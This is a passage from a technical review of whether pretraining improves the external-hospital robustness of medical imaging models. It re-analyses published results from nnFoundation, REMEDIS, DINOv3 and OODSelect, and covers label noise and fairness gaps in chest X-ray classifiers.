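The last row is included because the paper's main text and supplement report different internal averages, though their external averages match. The main text gives the pretrained CNN an internal average of 0.844, and its retained share for the from-scratch CNN implies an internal average of about 0.805. With these figures, pretraining has a larger internal benefit, which accounts for all of the external benefit. The supplement is probably the better source because it also gives intervals and results for individual tasks, but a discrepancy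 of one or two points was enough to change the conclusion.

### Twelve models in one comparison

*nnFoundation* pretrained a CNN and a vision transformer (ViT) on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes by hiding parts of each scan and training the network to fill them in. It then fine-tuned both, along with seven foundation models from other groups, in seven transfer settings. In each setting, the external test data came from a different centre, dataset or country than the training data. The comparison also included the same CNN and ViT trained from scratch, and nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network that adapts its design to each dataset, also trained from scratch.

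The table applies the slope-one line through the from-scratch CNN to all twelve models.

| Model | Internal Dice | External Dice | Expected external Dice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, pretrained | 0.849 | 0.749 | 0.738 | +0.011 |
| ViT, pretrained | 0.822 | 0.727 | 0.701 | +0.026 |
| MERLIN, pretrained | 0.829 | 0.705 | 0.711 | −0.006 |
| CTFM, pretrained | 0.821 | 0.682 | 0.700 | −0.018 |
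| MISFM, pretrained | 0.814 | 0.667 | 0.691 | −0.024 |
| VISTA3D, pretrained | 0.807 | 0.665 | 0.682 | −0.017 |
| VOCO, pretrained | 0.798 | 0.637 | 0.670 | −0.033 |
| SwinUNETR, pretrained | 0.772 | 0.549 | 0.637 | −0.088 |
| CURIA, pretrained | 0.737 | 0.627 | 0.595 | +0.032 |
| CNN, from scratch | 0.824 | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0 |
| nnU-Net, from scratch | 0.827 | 0.700 | 0.708 | −0.008 |
| ViT, from scratch | 0.655 | 0.512 | 0.502 | +0.010 |

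Six of the nine pretrained models fall below the line, so pretraining in general doesn't seem to add robustness here. The pretrained CNN is 0.011 above the line, but the other two from-scratch models are also about 0.01 away from it, so the CNN's gap is too small to distinguish from ordinary scatter.

A line through the two from-scratch models, a CNN and a ViT, has a slope of about 0.95, which gives some support for the assumed slope. But the ViT did very badly on some tasks, and two points are too few to test whether a straight line fits.

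Three of the models have nearly the same internal score, so comparing them requires almost no assumption about the slope. The pretrained ViT scored 0.822 internally and 0.727 externally, while the from-scratch CNN scored 0.824 and 0.704. The ViT was 2.3 points better externally despite a slightly lower internal score. MERLIN, which another group pretrained on 15,000 CT volumes, scored 0.829 internally and 0.705 externally, about the same externally as the from-scratch CNN.

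The ViT's result is the more interesting sign of robustness, but it may be due to the architecture rather than the pretraining. We can't use the from-scratch ViT to tell which, because its internal score was 17 points lower. The supplement gives paired intervals only for comparisons with the pretrained CNN, so we don't know how uncertain the ViT's 2.3-point advantage is.

*nnFoundation* claims that pretraining improved both accuracy and robustness, which it measures by retained share. Its supplement strongly supports the accuracy claim. The pretrained CNN scored 0.045 higher externally than its from-scratch version, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.074. Its retained share was 0.028 higher, but the interval runs from −0.007 to 0.056. Under the paper's own rule, a difference is supported only if the whole interval is above zero, so the robustness claim is not supported.

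### What the average hides across the seven settings

The settings vary widely around the average of 0.011. The next table compares the pretrained CNN with its from-scratch version in each setting, again using a slope-one line. It combines brain tumours and bladder cancer, and the values marked "about" are calculated from the overall averages.

| Setting | Internal gain | External gain | Expected external gain | Left over |
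|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart MRI, new centre | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.008 | +0.029 |
| Heart MRI, new dataset | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.008 | +0.014 |
| Whole heart, CT and MRI, new centre | about 0.009 | 0.076 | about 0.016 | about +0.06 |
| Pancreas MRI, new centres | −0.001 | 0.010 | −0.001 | +0.011 |
| Vertebrae CT, new dataset | 0.056 | 0.112 | 0.103 | +0.009 |
| Brain tumour and bladder cancer MRI, average | about 0.05 | about 0.03 | about 0.06 | about −0.03 |

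The internal gain predicts almost all of the largest external gain, which was on vertebrae. The heart scans provide better evidence of robustness, because the two CNNs were nearly equal internally and the pretrained one was clearly better at the new centre. In the first row, the 95% intervals for external Dice are 0.823–0.842 and 0.783–0.810. The first two rows share a training set, so their results are not fully independent. For brain tumours and bladder cancer, pretraining helped more internally than externally.

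These differences could reflect how well the pretraining scans covered each organ and type of scanner, but seven settings are too few to test that. With so few, one unusual setting can also change the average, which would be close to zero without the whole-heart result.

The experiment's short training schedule may favour the pretrained networks. Fine-tuning lasted 150 epochs instead of the usual 1,000, to limit overfitting to the training source. On the paper's main segmentation tasks, the pretrained CNN reached 99% of its full-schedule score with this short training, but networks trained from scratch may need longer.

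The pretraining collection could also contain other scans from the test hospitals. The developers removed 88,477 volumes that matched known test collections, but their method detects only duplicate files, so it would miss scans of different patients from the same hospital.

In a separate experiment that the paper calls "external validation", partner institutions fine-tuned the CNN on their own data and evaluated it in their own pipelines. Pretraining raised Dice by 0.042 across about 25 datasets when partners used 10% of their training cases, and by 0.011 across 28 datasets when they used all of them. This is useful evidence that pretraining helps a hospital with little labelled data, but it doesn't show how a model performs at a hospital where it hasn't been trained, which is what external performance means here.

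*Medical Image Segmentation*, in which adapted DINOv2 models beat from-scratch networks on every external dataset, comes closer to a matched comparison because the two kinds of model often performed about equally well on internal data. Their errors still differed, as the from-scratch networks drew boundaries more precisely and the foundation model more often missed small lesions. The study also found that a widely used polyp test set duplicates images from another benchmark, a further overlap hidden by different dataset names.

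### Larger networks and more photographs

Some influential papers on robustness include no model trained from scratch. In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) asked whether pretraining on many more everyday photographs would help with mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. Their baseline was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. Their best network was about 16 times larger and pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million web images.

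The best network gained 1.5 AUC points externally and 1.2 internally on mammograms, 1.9 and 1.2 on chest X-rays, and 6.3 and 5.3 accuracy points on skin conditions. Mustafa and colleagues conclude that pretraining at this scale "guards against performance degradation due to distribution shift", but internal scores rose too.

Network size and pretraining data both differ in that comparison. The paper's tables also allow a comparison with network size held fixed, between two copies of the large network, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on JFT. Values below are in percentage points, and the expected gains again assume a slope of one.

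| Comparison | Task | Internal gain | External gain | Expected external gain | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large JFT network against the baseline | Mammograms | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| | Chest X-rays | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
| | Skin conditions | 5.3 | 6.3 | 4.3 | +2.0 |
| JFT against ImageNet, same large network | Mammograms | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| | Chest X-rays | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | +0.8 |
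| | Skin conditions | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.9 |

When network size is held constant, the estimate of added robustness for the skin task changes from positive to negative, although without that control the task looks like the best evidence of added robustness. The skin task is also the least suitable for this calculation, because it has 27 classes and the external clinics mainly saw skin cancers, whereas eczema and psoriasis were the most common conditions in the training data. Much of the fall in the baseline's accuracy, from 58.7% to 22.3%, probably reflects this different mix of conditions.

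Another problem with the mammography figures is that the published internal and external scores come from different trained networks. This is easy to miss because it is in a footnote. The original training data included US cases, so Mustafa and colleagues retrained the networks on UK cases alone before testing them on US data.

For chest X-rays, the left-over gain is positive in both comparisons. The paper gives scores for 13 pretrained networks on this task, enough to check how closely external AUC tracks internal AUC. A straight line fitted to these scores has an R² of only about 0.41, and the networks typically fall 0.8 points from it. The large JFT network is about 0.6 points above the line, so its position isn't unusual.

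Different pairs of networks lead to opposite conclusions about whether JFT pretraining adds robustness. In the smallest design, the ImageNet and JFT versions had almost the same internal AUC (76.5 and 76.6), but the JFT version was 2.7 points better externally. Taken alone, this pair would make JFT pretraining appear to add a lot of robustness. In another design, the JFT version was 0.4 points better internally and 0.1 points worse externally.

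Mustafa and colleagues found that scores varied much more on external data than on internal data. For chest X-rays, external scores varied by over 4 points and internal scores by about 1. They interpret this as a sign that models with equal test performance can behave differently on external data, which seems right. It also means that the best network's AUC gain is weak evidence about pretraining unless we know how much similar networks differ.

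### REMEDIS, task by task

*Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) extended this approach with a method called REMEDIS. REMEDIS starts from a network pretrained on JFT. It then applies contrastive learning to unlabelled medical images, using two altered versions of the same image as the matching pair, and fine-tunes the network on the medical task.

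The most informative baseline is a network pretrained on JFT but not on the unlabelled medical images, because comparing it with REMEDIS shows what medical pretraining adds to photograph pretraining. The scores are AUCs except for skin conditions, where they are how often the correct diagnosis was among the model's top three. Gains are in percentage points.

| Task and external test | JFT baseline, internal → external | REMEDIS, internal → external | External gain | Expected external gain | Left over |
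|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, Australian cancer clinics | 0.923 → 0.755 | 0.926 → 0.763 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Diabetic macular edema, Australia | 0.891 → 0.718 | 0.902 → 0.731 | 1.3 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| Chest X-rays, NIH | 0.816 → 0.785 | 0.833 → 0.798 | 1.3 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| Lymph node metastases, colorectal cancer in Graz | 0.916 → 0.791 | 0.954 → 0.876 | 8.5 | 7.7 | +0.8 |
| Colorectal cancer survival, later patients in Graz | 0.699 → 0.664 | 0.748 → 0.712 | 4.8 | 5.2 | −0.4 |
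| Mammograms, US hospital | 0.869 → 0.711 | 0.870 → 0.725 | 1.4 | 0.2 | +1.2 |

REMEDIS had the better external score on every task, by 3.0 points on average. That average is almost exactly what its internal gains would predict if each internal point added one external point, with three tasks above the prediction and three below. If each internal point added only 0.7 external points, about 0.9 points of the average gain would be unexplained, mostly because of the metastasis task, so the table doesn't rule out a modest robustness benefit.

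Against the weaker ImageNet baseline, the left-over gains range from −3.0 to +2.6 points and average slightly below zero.

Mammography is the exception worth following up, because the two networks had practically the same internal AUC but REMEDIS was 1.4 points better at the US hospital. Its medical pretraining used mammograms from the UK and from hospitals in five Indian cities. Exposure to more scanners and patients could plausibly have helped there without improving the UK score. But the result comes from one external hospital, and the paper's intervals come from repeating the training up to ten times. They show that the gain isn't due to a lucky training run, but they don't measure how much it might change with another sample of patients.

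The external tests also measure different things. The survival test used later patients from the same institution, so it tests a change over time rather than a change of hospital. The metastasis test changed both the institution and the cancer type, from breast to colorectal.

Azizi and colleagues claim that REMEDIS performs better on external data and needs much less labelled data to adapt to a new site, and their results support both claims. They don't claim that it is more robust than its internal score predicts. They are less careful about internal performance in the abstract, where they describe an improvement of up to 11.5% over "a strong supervised baseline". That figure matches the gap to the ImageNet network on metastases. The largest internal gain over the JFT network, which they call the strong baseline elsewhere in the paper, is about 7%.

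### Equal internal scores with different shortcuts

The source of the pretraining images can matter even when it hardly changes the internal score. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared pretraining on ImageNet with pretraining on RadImageNet, a dataset of radiology images. The study used public chest X-ray and CT datasets and introduced confounders, which are features that predict the label in the training data but aren't signs of disease. Some were artificial, and others came from the data itself.

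ImageNet and RadImageNet pretraining gave similar classification performance, but the ImageNet models were much more likely to rely on the confounders. If a confounder is absent at a new hospital, or is associated with healthy patients there, an ImageNet model could lose more accuracy than a RadImageNet model with the same internal score, which would be a difference in effective robustness.

The experiment is better evidence of what causes such a difference than of how large it usually is, because researchers control how strongly an artificial confounder predicts the label, and data from a real hospital may contain a weaker confounder or none. Juodelyte and colleagues recommend that anyone using ImageNet weights run similar tests. This is sensible because an ordinary internal test would not reveal the problem.

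### The DINOv3 chest X-ray study

Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv3 with its predecessor, DINOv2, and with ImageNet pretraining in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*. All three sets of weights come from non-medical images. For the external tests, they trained a transformer and a CNN on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert at two image resolutions, with the same seven labels.

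These are the results at the higher resolution, 512 × 512 pixels. "Internal" is the score that the paper compares with each external one.

| Network | Pretraining | ChestX-ray14: internal AUC | External AUC | Drop | CheXpert: internal AUC | External AUC | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | ImageNet | 77.6 | 76.7 | 0.9 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 2.3 |
| Transformer | DINOv2 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 82.8 | 80.1 | 2.7 |
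| Transformer | DINOv3 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 1.2 | 83.0 | 80.6 | 2.3 |
| CNN | ImageNet | 78.6 | 77.0 | 1.5 | 82.5 | 79.8 | 2.7 |
| CNN | DINOv3 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 1.0 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 2.6 |

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues describe the DINOv3 CNN's 1.0-point drop on ChestX-ray14 as the smallest, but their table shows a 0.9-point drop for the ImageNet transformer. That transformer also has the lowest external AUC of the five networks, so ranking them by drop would put the worst choice for the external hospital first.

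Including the lower-resolution versions, the comparison has ten networks, four of them pretrained with DINOv3. On both external datasets, all four DINOv3 networks score about 0.1 to 0.6 points above a line fitted to the other six. Those six typically lie 0.2 to 0.3 points above or below the line. DINOv3 may therefore add a little effective robustness over the older pretraining methods, but most of its external advantage follows from its higher internal scores.

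The internal scores raise a more basic doubt. The table's caption describes them as MIMIC-CXR test results, so each network should have one score for the seven shared labels, but each has two, about four points apart. The scores may come from networks trained on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. If so, the "drop" is the loss from training elsewhere, like the gap between the NIH and Rhode Island networks, and the line does not measure effective robustness.

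This problem doesn't affect the external ranking. DINOv3 had the highest external AUC for both designs at 512 × 512 pixels, and the higher resolution improved every network's external AUC by 0.8 to 1.5 points. When a study compares a high-resolution pretrained model with a low-resolution alternative, readers could easily mistake the effect of resolution for a benefit of pretraining.

The study also shows that an advantage under one kind of change may not extend to another. When the team randomly corrupted training labels in a Vietnamese dataset, DINOv3 fell behind ImageNet pretraining. Its AUC fell from 90.3 with clean labels to 77.9 with 40% corruption, while the AUC for ImageNet pretraining fell from 86.4 to 80.7. In a separate paediatric dataset, DINOv3 had no significant advantage even with the original labels.

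### What a paper should report

A paper that claims a robustness benefit from pretraining should report at least the following:

1. **Paired scores for every model.** The internal and external scores should come from the same trained networks and use the same labels. Each external site needs its own result, since an average can combine a large gain at one with a loss at another.
2. **A from-scratch version of the pretrained model.** It should have the same architecture, image resolution and task data, and developers should tune it just as carefully. If from-scratch networks need longer training, they should get it.
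3. **The comparison models and the line fitted to them.** Readers need the individual scores, the slope and the typical distance of the models from the line. If the scores don't follow a line, or the team can't afford enough models, the paper should compare several pretrained and from-scratch models with closely matched internal scores.
4. **All the data used before the external test.** This includes the images used for pretraining and for choosing settings. The paper should explain how the team looked for duplicates and whether the test hospital supplied any other images.
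5. **Both relative and effective robustness.** Together they show how much of the external gain the internal score explains.
6. **Intervals for those two differences.** Separate intervals for each model's score aren't enough. The calculation should resample patients and include repeated training runs, because either source of variation can be larger than the claimed benefit.
7. **The cohorts and the decision threshold.** For a classifier, readers need the disease prevalence, the main patient characteristics, and the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold chosen before the external test. For segmentation, they need the sizes of the structures and the number the model missed.

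Most of this requires no data from new external patients. Training the extra models takes the most resources, but a team that can't train them can still publish the paired internal and external scores of every network it did train, including the weaker ones from tuning. Other researchers could then check the line themselves.

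## Looking for patient groups hidden by the external average: chest X-ray experiments

An external score is an average over patients, so effective robustness is an average too. A model can lie on or above the baseline line and still fail a large group of patients if it does well enough on the rest.

### How an average can hide a group

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which a model for detecting pneumothorax had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Patients with a tube have already been diagnosed, so the model is most useful for patients without a tube, but it is likely to miss them.

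Suppose that 80% of pneumothorax patients have a tube in the home hospital's test set and 70% do at the new hospital. The table below gives the sensitivity of hypothetical models that rely on tubes to different degrees.

| Model | Patients with a tube | Patients without a tube | All, home hospital | All, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores tubes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Relies on them somewhat | 0.85 | 0.625 | 0.805 | 0.783 |
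| Relies on them heavily | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.860 | 0.815 |
| Pretrained, relies on them heavily | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.892 | 0.843 |

On probit axes, the first three models fall almost exactly on a rising line. If they are the comparison models, the pretrained model lies about 0.6 points above that line, so its effective robustness is positive. It also has the best average at both hospitals, but it misses half the patients without a tube, while the model with the worst averages misses only a quarter.

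### Searching for the hidden images

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for such failures that didn't require deciding beforehand which patients to look at. The team trained 1,800 networks to tell chest X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none. The training images came from CheXpert, the NIH collection, PadChest and VinDr-CXR, and the external test set was 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR. The networks ranged from older convolutional designs to vision transformers, some pretrained and some trained from scratch.

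Over all the external images, internal and external accuracy correlated at about 0.85 on the probit scale. That is a strong linear relationship by the standards of this literature, although the scatter around the line is still about half the scatter around the average.

The search method, OODSelect, looks for external images on which this relation reverses:

1. Record whether each network classified each external image correctly.
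2. Choose how many images to select, S.
3. Give every image a weight between 0 and 1, and calculate each network's accuracy on the weighted images.
4. Adjust the weights step by step to minimise the following quantity:

correlation(internal accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

The first term lowers the correlation, and the second keeps the total weight close to S. Most weights end up near 0 or 1, so most images are effectively either left out or included. The networks and their internal accuracies don't change.

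The table compares these selections with random ones and with the images that the most networks got wrong.

| Images selected | Share of external set | Correlation, OODSelect | Correlation, random images | Correlation, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | −0.69 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1% | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 7% | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| 10,000 | 14% | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
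| 40,000 | 56% | −0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 50,000 | 70% | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Salaudeen and colleagues treat correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak, so the largest selection for which they count the correlation as inverse has 55,000 images. They report that correlation as −0.60 in the main text but −0.46 in the appendix.

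### "Worst on up to 75% of patients"

Jarvis reports in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT article, that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior researcher, says in the article that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 75% comes from the chest X-rays and the 6% from a benchmark of sketches.

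The 75% claim goes further than the results support. The study counted images, not patients, and the "first hospital" was four pooled collections. More importantly, with a correlation of −0.46, internal accuracy explains only about a fifth of the variation between networks on those images. The best networks tended to do worse there, but that is much weaker than always coming last. The claim holds up much better for the selection of 40,000 images (56% of the external set), where the networks' rank order nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.98.

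A correlation also does not measure how much accuracy the better networks lose. Suppose one network is 5 points more accurate than another on the full external set but 1 point less accurate on the selected 77%. It must then be about 25 points more accurate on the remaining 23%. A hospital that cared only about its overall error rate would still be right to choose the first network.

Images that every network classifies the same way can make the affected group look larger than it is. For example, suppose accuracy on 5,000 images falls from 60% for the weakest network to 40% for the strongest. If we add 45,000 images that every network gets right, accuracy on the combined 50,000 is 96% for the weakest network and 94% for the strongest. The negative correlation on ordinary axes does not change, although the better network does worse on only a tenth of the images. We don't know how many images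 in the real selections are classified the same way by every network, so 77% is best read as an upper limit on the share of images that better networks handle worse.

### Would such a search always find something?

A search through 71,433 images for a subset with an inverse relation would probably find one. OODSelect found at least a small inverse subset in all seven benchmark settings that Salaudeen and colleagues tested, including photographs and online comments, so the existence of such a subset is weak evidence. Its size is more informative, because it ranged from 6% to 77% of the external set, and a search that could fit any data equally well shouldn't produce such different results.

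As their main safeguard, Salaudeen and colleagues tested the selected images on networks that had not been used to select them. They used 60% of the networks to select images, 20% to choose the search settings and the final 20% to calculate the correlations. They also separated networks by architecture family, for instance by selecting images with one family and testing on another. The inverse relation weakened but remained.

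Random subsets of reasonable size kept the usual strong positive correlation, so taking a subset doesn't by itself cause the reversal. Subsets of the hardest images had correlations near zero or moderately negative, until the subsets were large enough to include many easier images. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that OODSelect doesn't just pick out difficult or mislabelled cases.

They also repeated the analysis with rank correlations, which a few extreme networks can't distort. For chest X-rays the results agree, with −0.87 at 50,000 images and −0.32 at 55,000. But the paper's claim that its conclusions don't change is too broad, because a pathology result changes sign. On 60,000 tissue patches from one Camelyon17 hospital, the ordinary correlation was −0.62 and the rank correlation was +0.28, probably because of a few unusual networks.

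None of these checks used new patients. The final test ran new networks on the images the search had already picked. Its result shows that different networks share a pattern of errors on these particular X-rays, but not that anyone could recognise a new patient who belongs to the group.

Mislabelled images could also pass all of these checks. If an X-ray's label is wrong, a better network is more likely to give the right answer and be marked wrong, so measured accuracy on such images falls as networks improve. This would also hold for new networks and new architectures. If 5% of the labels were wrong, about 3,600 images would be mislabelled, enough to make up most of a selection of 5,000.

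The comparison with the hardest images doesn't rule this out. In the smallest of those selections, virtually every network was probably wrong on every image, which left no variation to correlate with anything. In selections of 5,000 to 10,000 images, where the networks differ more, the correlation was around −0.4, which a mixture of difficult and mislabelled images might produce. Radiologists could check this fairly cheaply by re-reading a few hundred of the selected X-rays.

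### Are the selected X-rays clinically coherent?

The pattern would be more useful, and harder to dismiss as label error, if the selected images came from recognisable kinds of patient. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the selected and full sets differed significantly in sex, race, the combination of sex and ethnicity, support devices, and the label "Pleural Other", for less common conditions of the lining around the lungs. They conclude that networks with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart).

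The support devices are interesting because they include chest tubes. Otherwise, the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In a sample this large, even a small difference in composition can be statistically significant. For example, 39% of the selected X-rays had no finding, compared with 38% overall.

The figures for "Pleural Other" are also puzzling. The paper gives its prevalence as 68% in the selection and 61% overall. If 39% of the selected X-rays had no finding, at most 61% of them could have a pleural condition. The 68% may be a share of only the X-rays whose reports mention such a condition, but the paper doesn't explain the figure.

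A larger share of pleural conditions among the selected images doesn't prove that better networks do worse on pleural conditions in general. To test that, researchers would plot the networks' accuracy on all external patients with pleural conditions, selected or not, against their internal accuracy.

Salaudeen and colleagues also made a separate selection at each size and found that smaller selections overlapped with larger ones more than expected by chance. This shows that the search is stable, but it would also be stable if it were picking out mislabelled images.

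#### What the experiment shows about pretraining

The 1,800 networks included pretrained and from-scratch versions, but the published results pool them. Plotting the two kinds separately on the selected images would be worthwhile, because a pretrained network that kept its accuracy there would be robust in a way the overall average can't show.

Only zero-shot vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, have separate results. On the selected chest X-rays, their internal and external accuracy had a strong positive correlation of 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness. Both sets of X-rays may be external for these models, or, because the collections are public, both may have been in their training data.

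### When a strong line means that the test is too gentle

A tight line between internal and external accuracy can also mean that the test set fails to expose shortcuts. Salaudeen and colleagues call such a benchmark "misspecified".

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), gives the condition for a proper test. The link between the shortcut and the label has to reverse from the internal to the external data, or the shortcut has to become much less informative compared with the noise around it.

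The chest-tube example shows why a small change isn't enough. When the share of pneumothorax patients with a tube fell from 80% to 70%, relying on tubes still helped at the new hospital. If the share fell to 30%, the sensitivities of the four models would be 0.75, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.65, and the model that ignores tubes would have the highest. For the three comparison models, the slope of the line changes sign when about 56% of the patients have a tube. Above that share, models that rely on the shortcut score higher at the new hospital.

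The audit covered datasets from two benchmark collections, DomainBed and WILDS. The clearest medical figures come from the OODSelect experiments, where the correlation on the full external sets was 0.85 for MIMIC-CXR and 0.99 and 0.80 for two Camelyon17 hospitals. By the misspecification argument, all three would be doubtful tests of whether a model relies on shortcuts. However, the rank correlation at the second Camelyon17 hospital was only 0.48, so the linear trend there may depend heavily on a few very weak or very strong networks.

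This is a problem for effective robustness because the measure needs comparison models that follow a line, and a line is most likely where shortcuts do little harm on average. High effective robustness on such a test set is therefore useful mainly when the hospital's future patients resemble the ones tested.

Stanford HAI reports the team's advice to prefer benchmarks where internal and external accuracy don't fall on a line. That advice needs care, because the line can also disappear when the test set has too few independent patients or slides, as may have happened on Camelyon17. It is better to look for a known change in the shortcut. The team suggests natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can suddenly change who comes to hospital and how staff take images. For pneumothorax, the obvious test is a set of X-rays taken before anyone inserted a chest tube.

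The OODSelect results also suggest that the word "misspecified" is slightly too strong. The companion paper says that benchmarks with a line don't include harmful changes in shortcuts. If the inverse relation on MIMIC-CXR is real, a benchmark with a strong line can include such changes when the other images outweigh them. The problem may then be the average rather than the dataset. The OODSelect preprint says that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of aggregation. The conference abstract by Salaudeen and colleagues says only that it "can be", which fits the evidence better.

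### Labels taken from radiology reports

Label errors can mislead a search like OODSelect. If networks learn from wrong labels, the errors can also weaken or reverse the line.

This matters for chest X-rays because few of the labels come from a radiologist who looked at the image in order to label it. According to *On the limits of cross-domain* (2020), a set of conference slides, rule-based software labelled the NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR collections. People labelled 27% of PadChest by hand, and a neural network labelled the rest. Several groups have since relabelled NIH images, and the slides report poor agreement between their labels.

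Sanyal and colleagues, who reversed the line on satellite images by corrupting labels with probability 0.5, also varied the rate of label errors on a simpler task. Networks had to separate handwritten digits below 5 from the others, and each digit's colour partly predicted its label. In the external test, the labels were correct and colour predicted them less reliably. Networks with higher internal accuracy also had higher external accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower external accuracy at higher error rates.

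Their theorem about linear classifiers assumes that the classifier gives noticeable weight to the irrelevant features it uses, that the shift pushes those features against the correct answer on average, and that the classifier's correct answers aren't too clear-cut. The chance that the shift turns a correct answer into an error is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

Here n is the number of irrelevant features in use, and τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on them. The average push against the correct answer is γ, the spread of the shift is σ, and C is the classifier's highest score for any case on the side it gets right. Each feature's push does little damage alone, but the pushes add up. In an invented example with τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.2 and C = 4, the chance of an error is at least 2% with 25 irrelevant features, 30% with 50, 72% with 100 and 96% with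 200.

Memorising wrong labels increases n, and a shortcut can add to the problem. Sanyal and colleagues argue that if a network learns an easy clue, such as a scanner mark, and neglects the signs of disease, those signs effectively become irrelevant features too.

How much of this happens in chest radiography is unclear, because Sanyal and colleagues used no medical images and the label errors they studied were random. Software that extracts labels from radiology reports tends to make the same mistake whenever a radiologist uses a particular phrase, and a network may learn that mistake as if it were a rule. Such errors could be more harmful than random ones at a hospital whose radiologists write differently, or less harmful because the network can fit them without memorising individual images.

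It is also unclear whether methods designed to tolerate label errors would help. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) shows theoretically that label errors increase the damage from shortcuts. But in its experiments on real benchmarks, methods that were more robust to label errors didn't reliably beat ordinary training.

In a comparison of pretrained and from-scratch networks, the practical risk is that one group memorises more of the wrong labels than the other. If the from-scratch networks train for much longer and fit the wrong labels completely, they may do worse externally for that reason alone. Reporting each network's final accuracy on its training labels would show whether this had happened. A cleaner external test set, labelled by several radiologists, would remove the separate problem of marking correct answers as wrong.

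### Overall performance carries over better than fairness

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied groups defined in advance, which avoids the main weakness of OODSelect. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on a combination of CheXpert, the NIH collection, SIIM, PadChest and VinDr-CXR. Each network learned to recognise one of four things: an X-ray with no finding, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), pneumothorax or an enlarged heart.

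For each task, Yang and colleagues measured a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often a network misses disease. They compared patients aged 80–100 with those aged 18–40, Black with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men. Within MIMIC-CXR, the gap between age groups was as large as 30 points.

Networks with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUC on the external data, for every combination of task and patient characteristic. The fairness gaps behaved much less predictably:

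| Relation between internal and external fairness gap | Combinations, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.5 or more | 8 |
| Weak positive correlation, below 0.5 | 3 |
| Negative correlation | 5 |

For effusion and age, the correlation between internal and external gaps was 0.98, so choosing a network with a small internal gap would have worked well externally. But for pneumothorax and the comparison of Black women with White men, the correlation was −0.50, and networks that were fairer internally tended to be less fair externally. The reported p-value implies that the −0.50 comes from only about 30 networks or settings, which would give a 95% interval from roughly −0.7 to −0.2.

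Part of the contrast between AUC and fairness gaps may come from how they are measured. The rate of missed disease depends on a decision threshold, unlike AUC. A gap is also a difference between two groups, and each may contain few diseased patients. The MIMIC-CXR test set had 5,027 images from Black women. If 3.4% of them showed a pneumothorax, as in the whole dataset, there would be about 170 such images, and a miss rate of 30% would be uncertain by about ±7 percentage points. Such noise usually pulls a correlation towards zero, so it could explain the weak correlations more easily than the clearly negative one.

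Yang and colleagues also split the external gap into two parts:

external gap = internal gap + (change in group 1 − change in group 2)

One network trained on CheXpert wrongly labelled ill women and ill men as having no finding at practically the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, this error became 3.9 points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men, which produced a gap of about 3 points. Nearly all of that gap came from the change of hospital, and no internal test could have shown it.

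Yang and colleagues compared ways of selecting a network using only internal data. Choosing networks whose features contained the least information about patients' demographics gave fairer external results than choosing the network with the smallest internal gap, averaged over 42 combinations of external dataset, task and characteristic. The reported p-values are as small as 10⁻⁹⁴, but they seem to come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap repetitions. More repetitions would make them smaller, so the size of the improvement across the 42 combinations is better evidence.

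All the networks had the same architecture and started from ImageNet weights, so the study can't show whether pretraining makes external performance more or less equal between groups. But it does show that a good line for overall AUC doesn't guarantee a good line for each group. A small gap between groups isn't sufficient evidence of good performance either, because a model that performs equally badly for every group also has a small gap.

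### How to check patient groups

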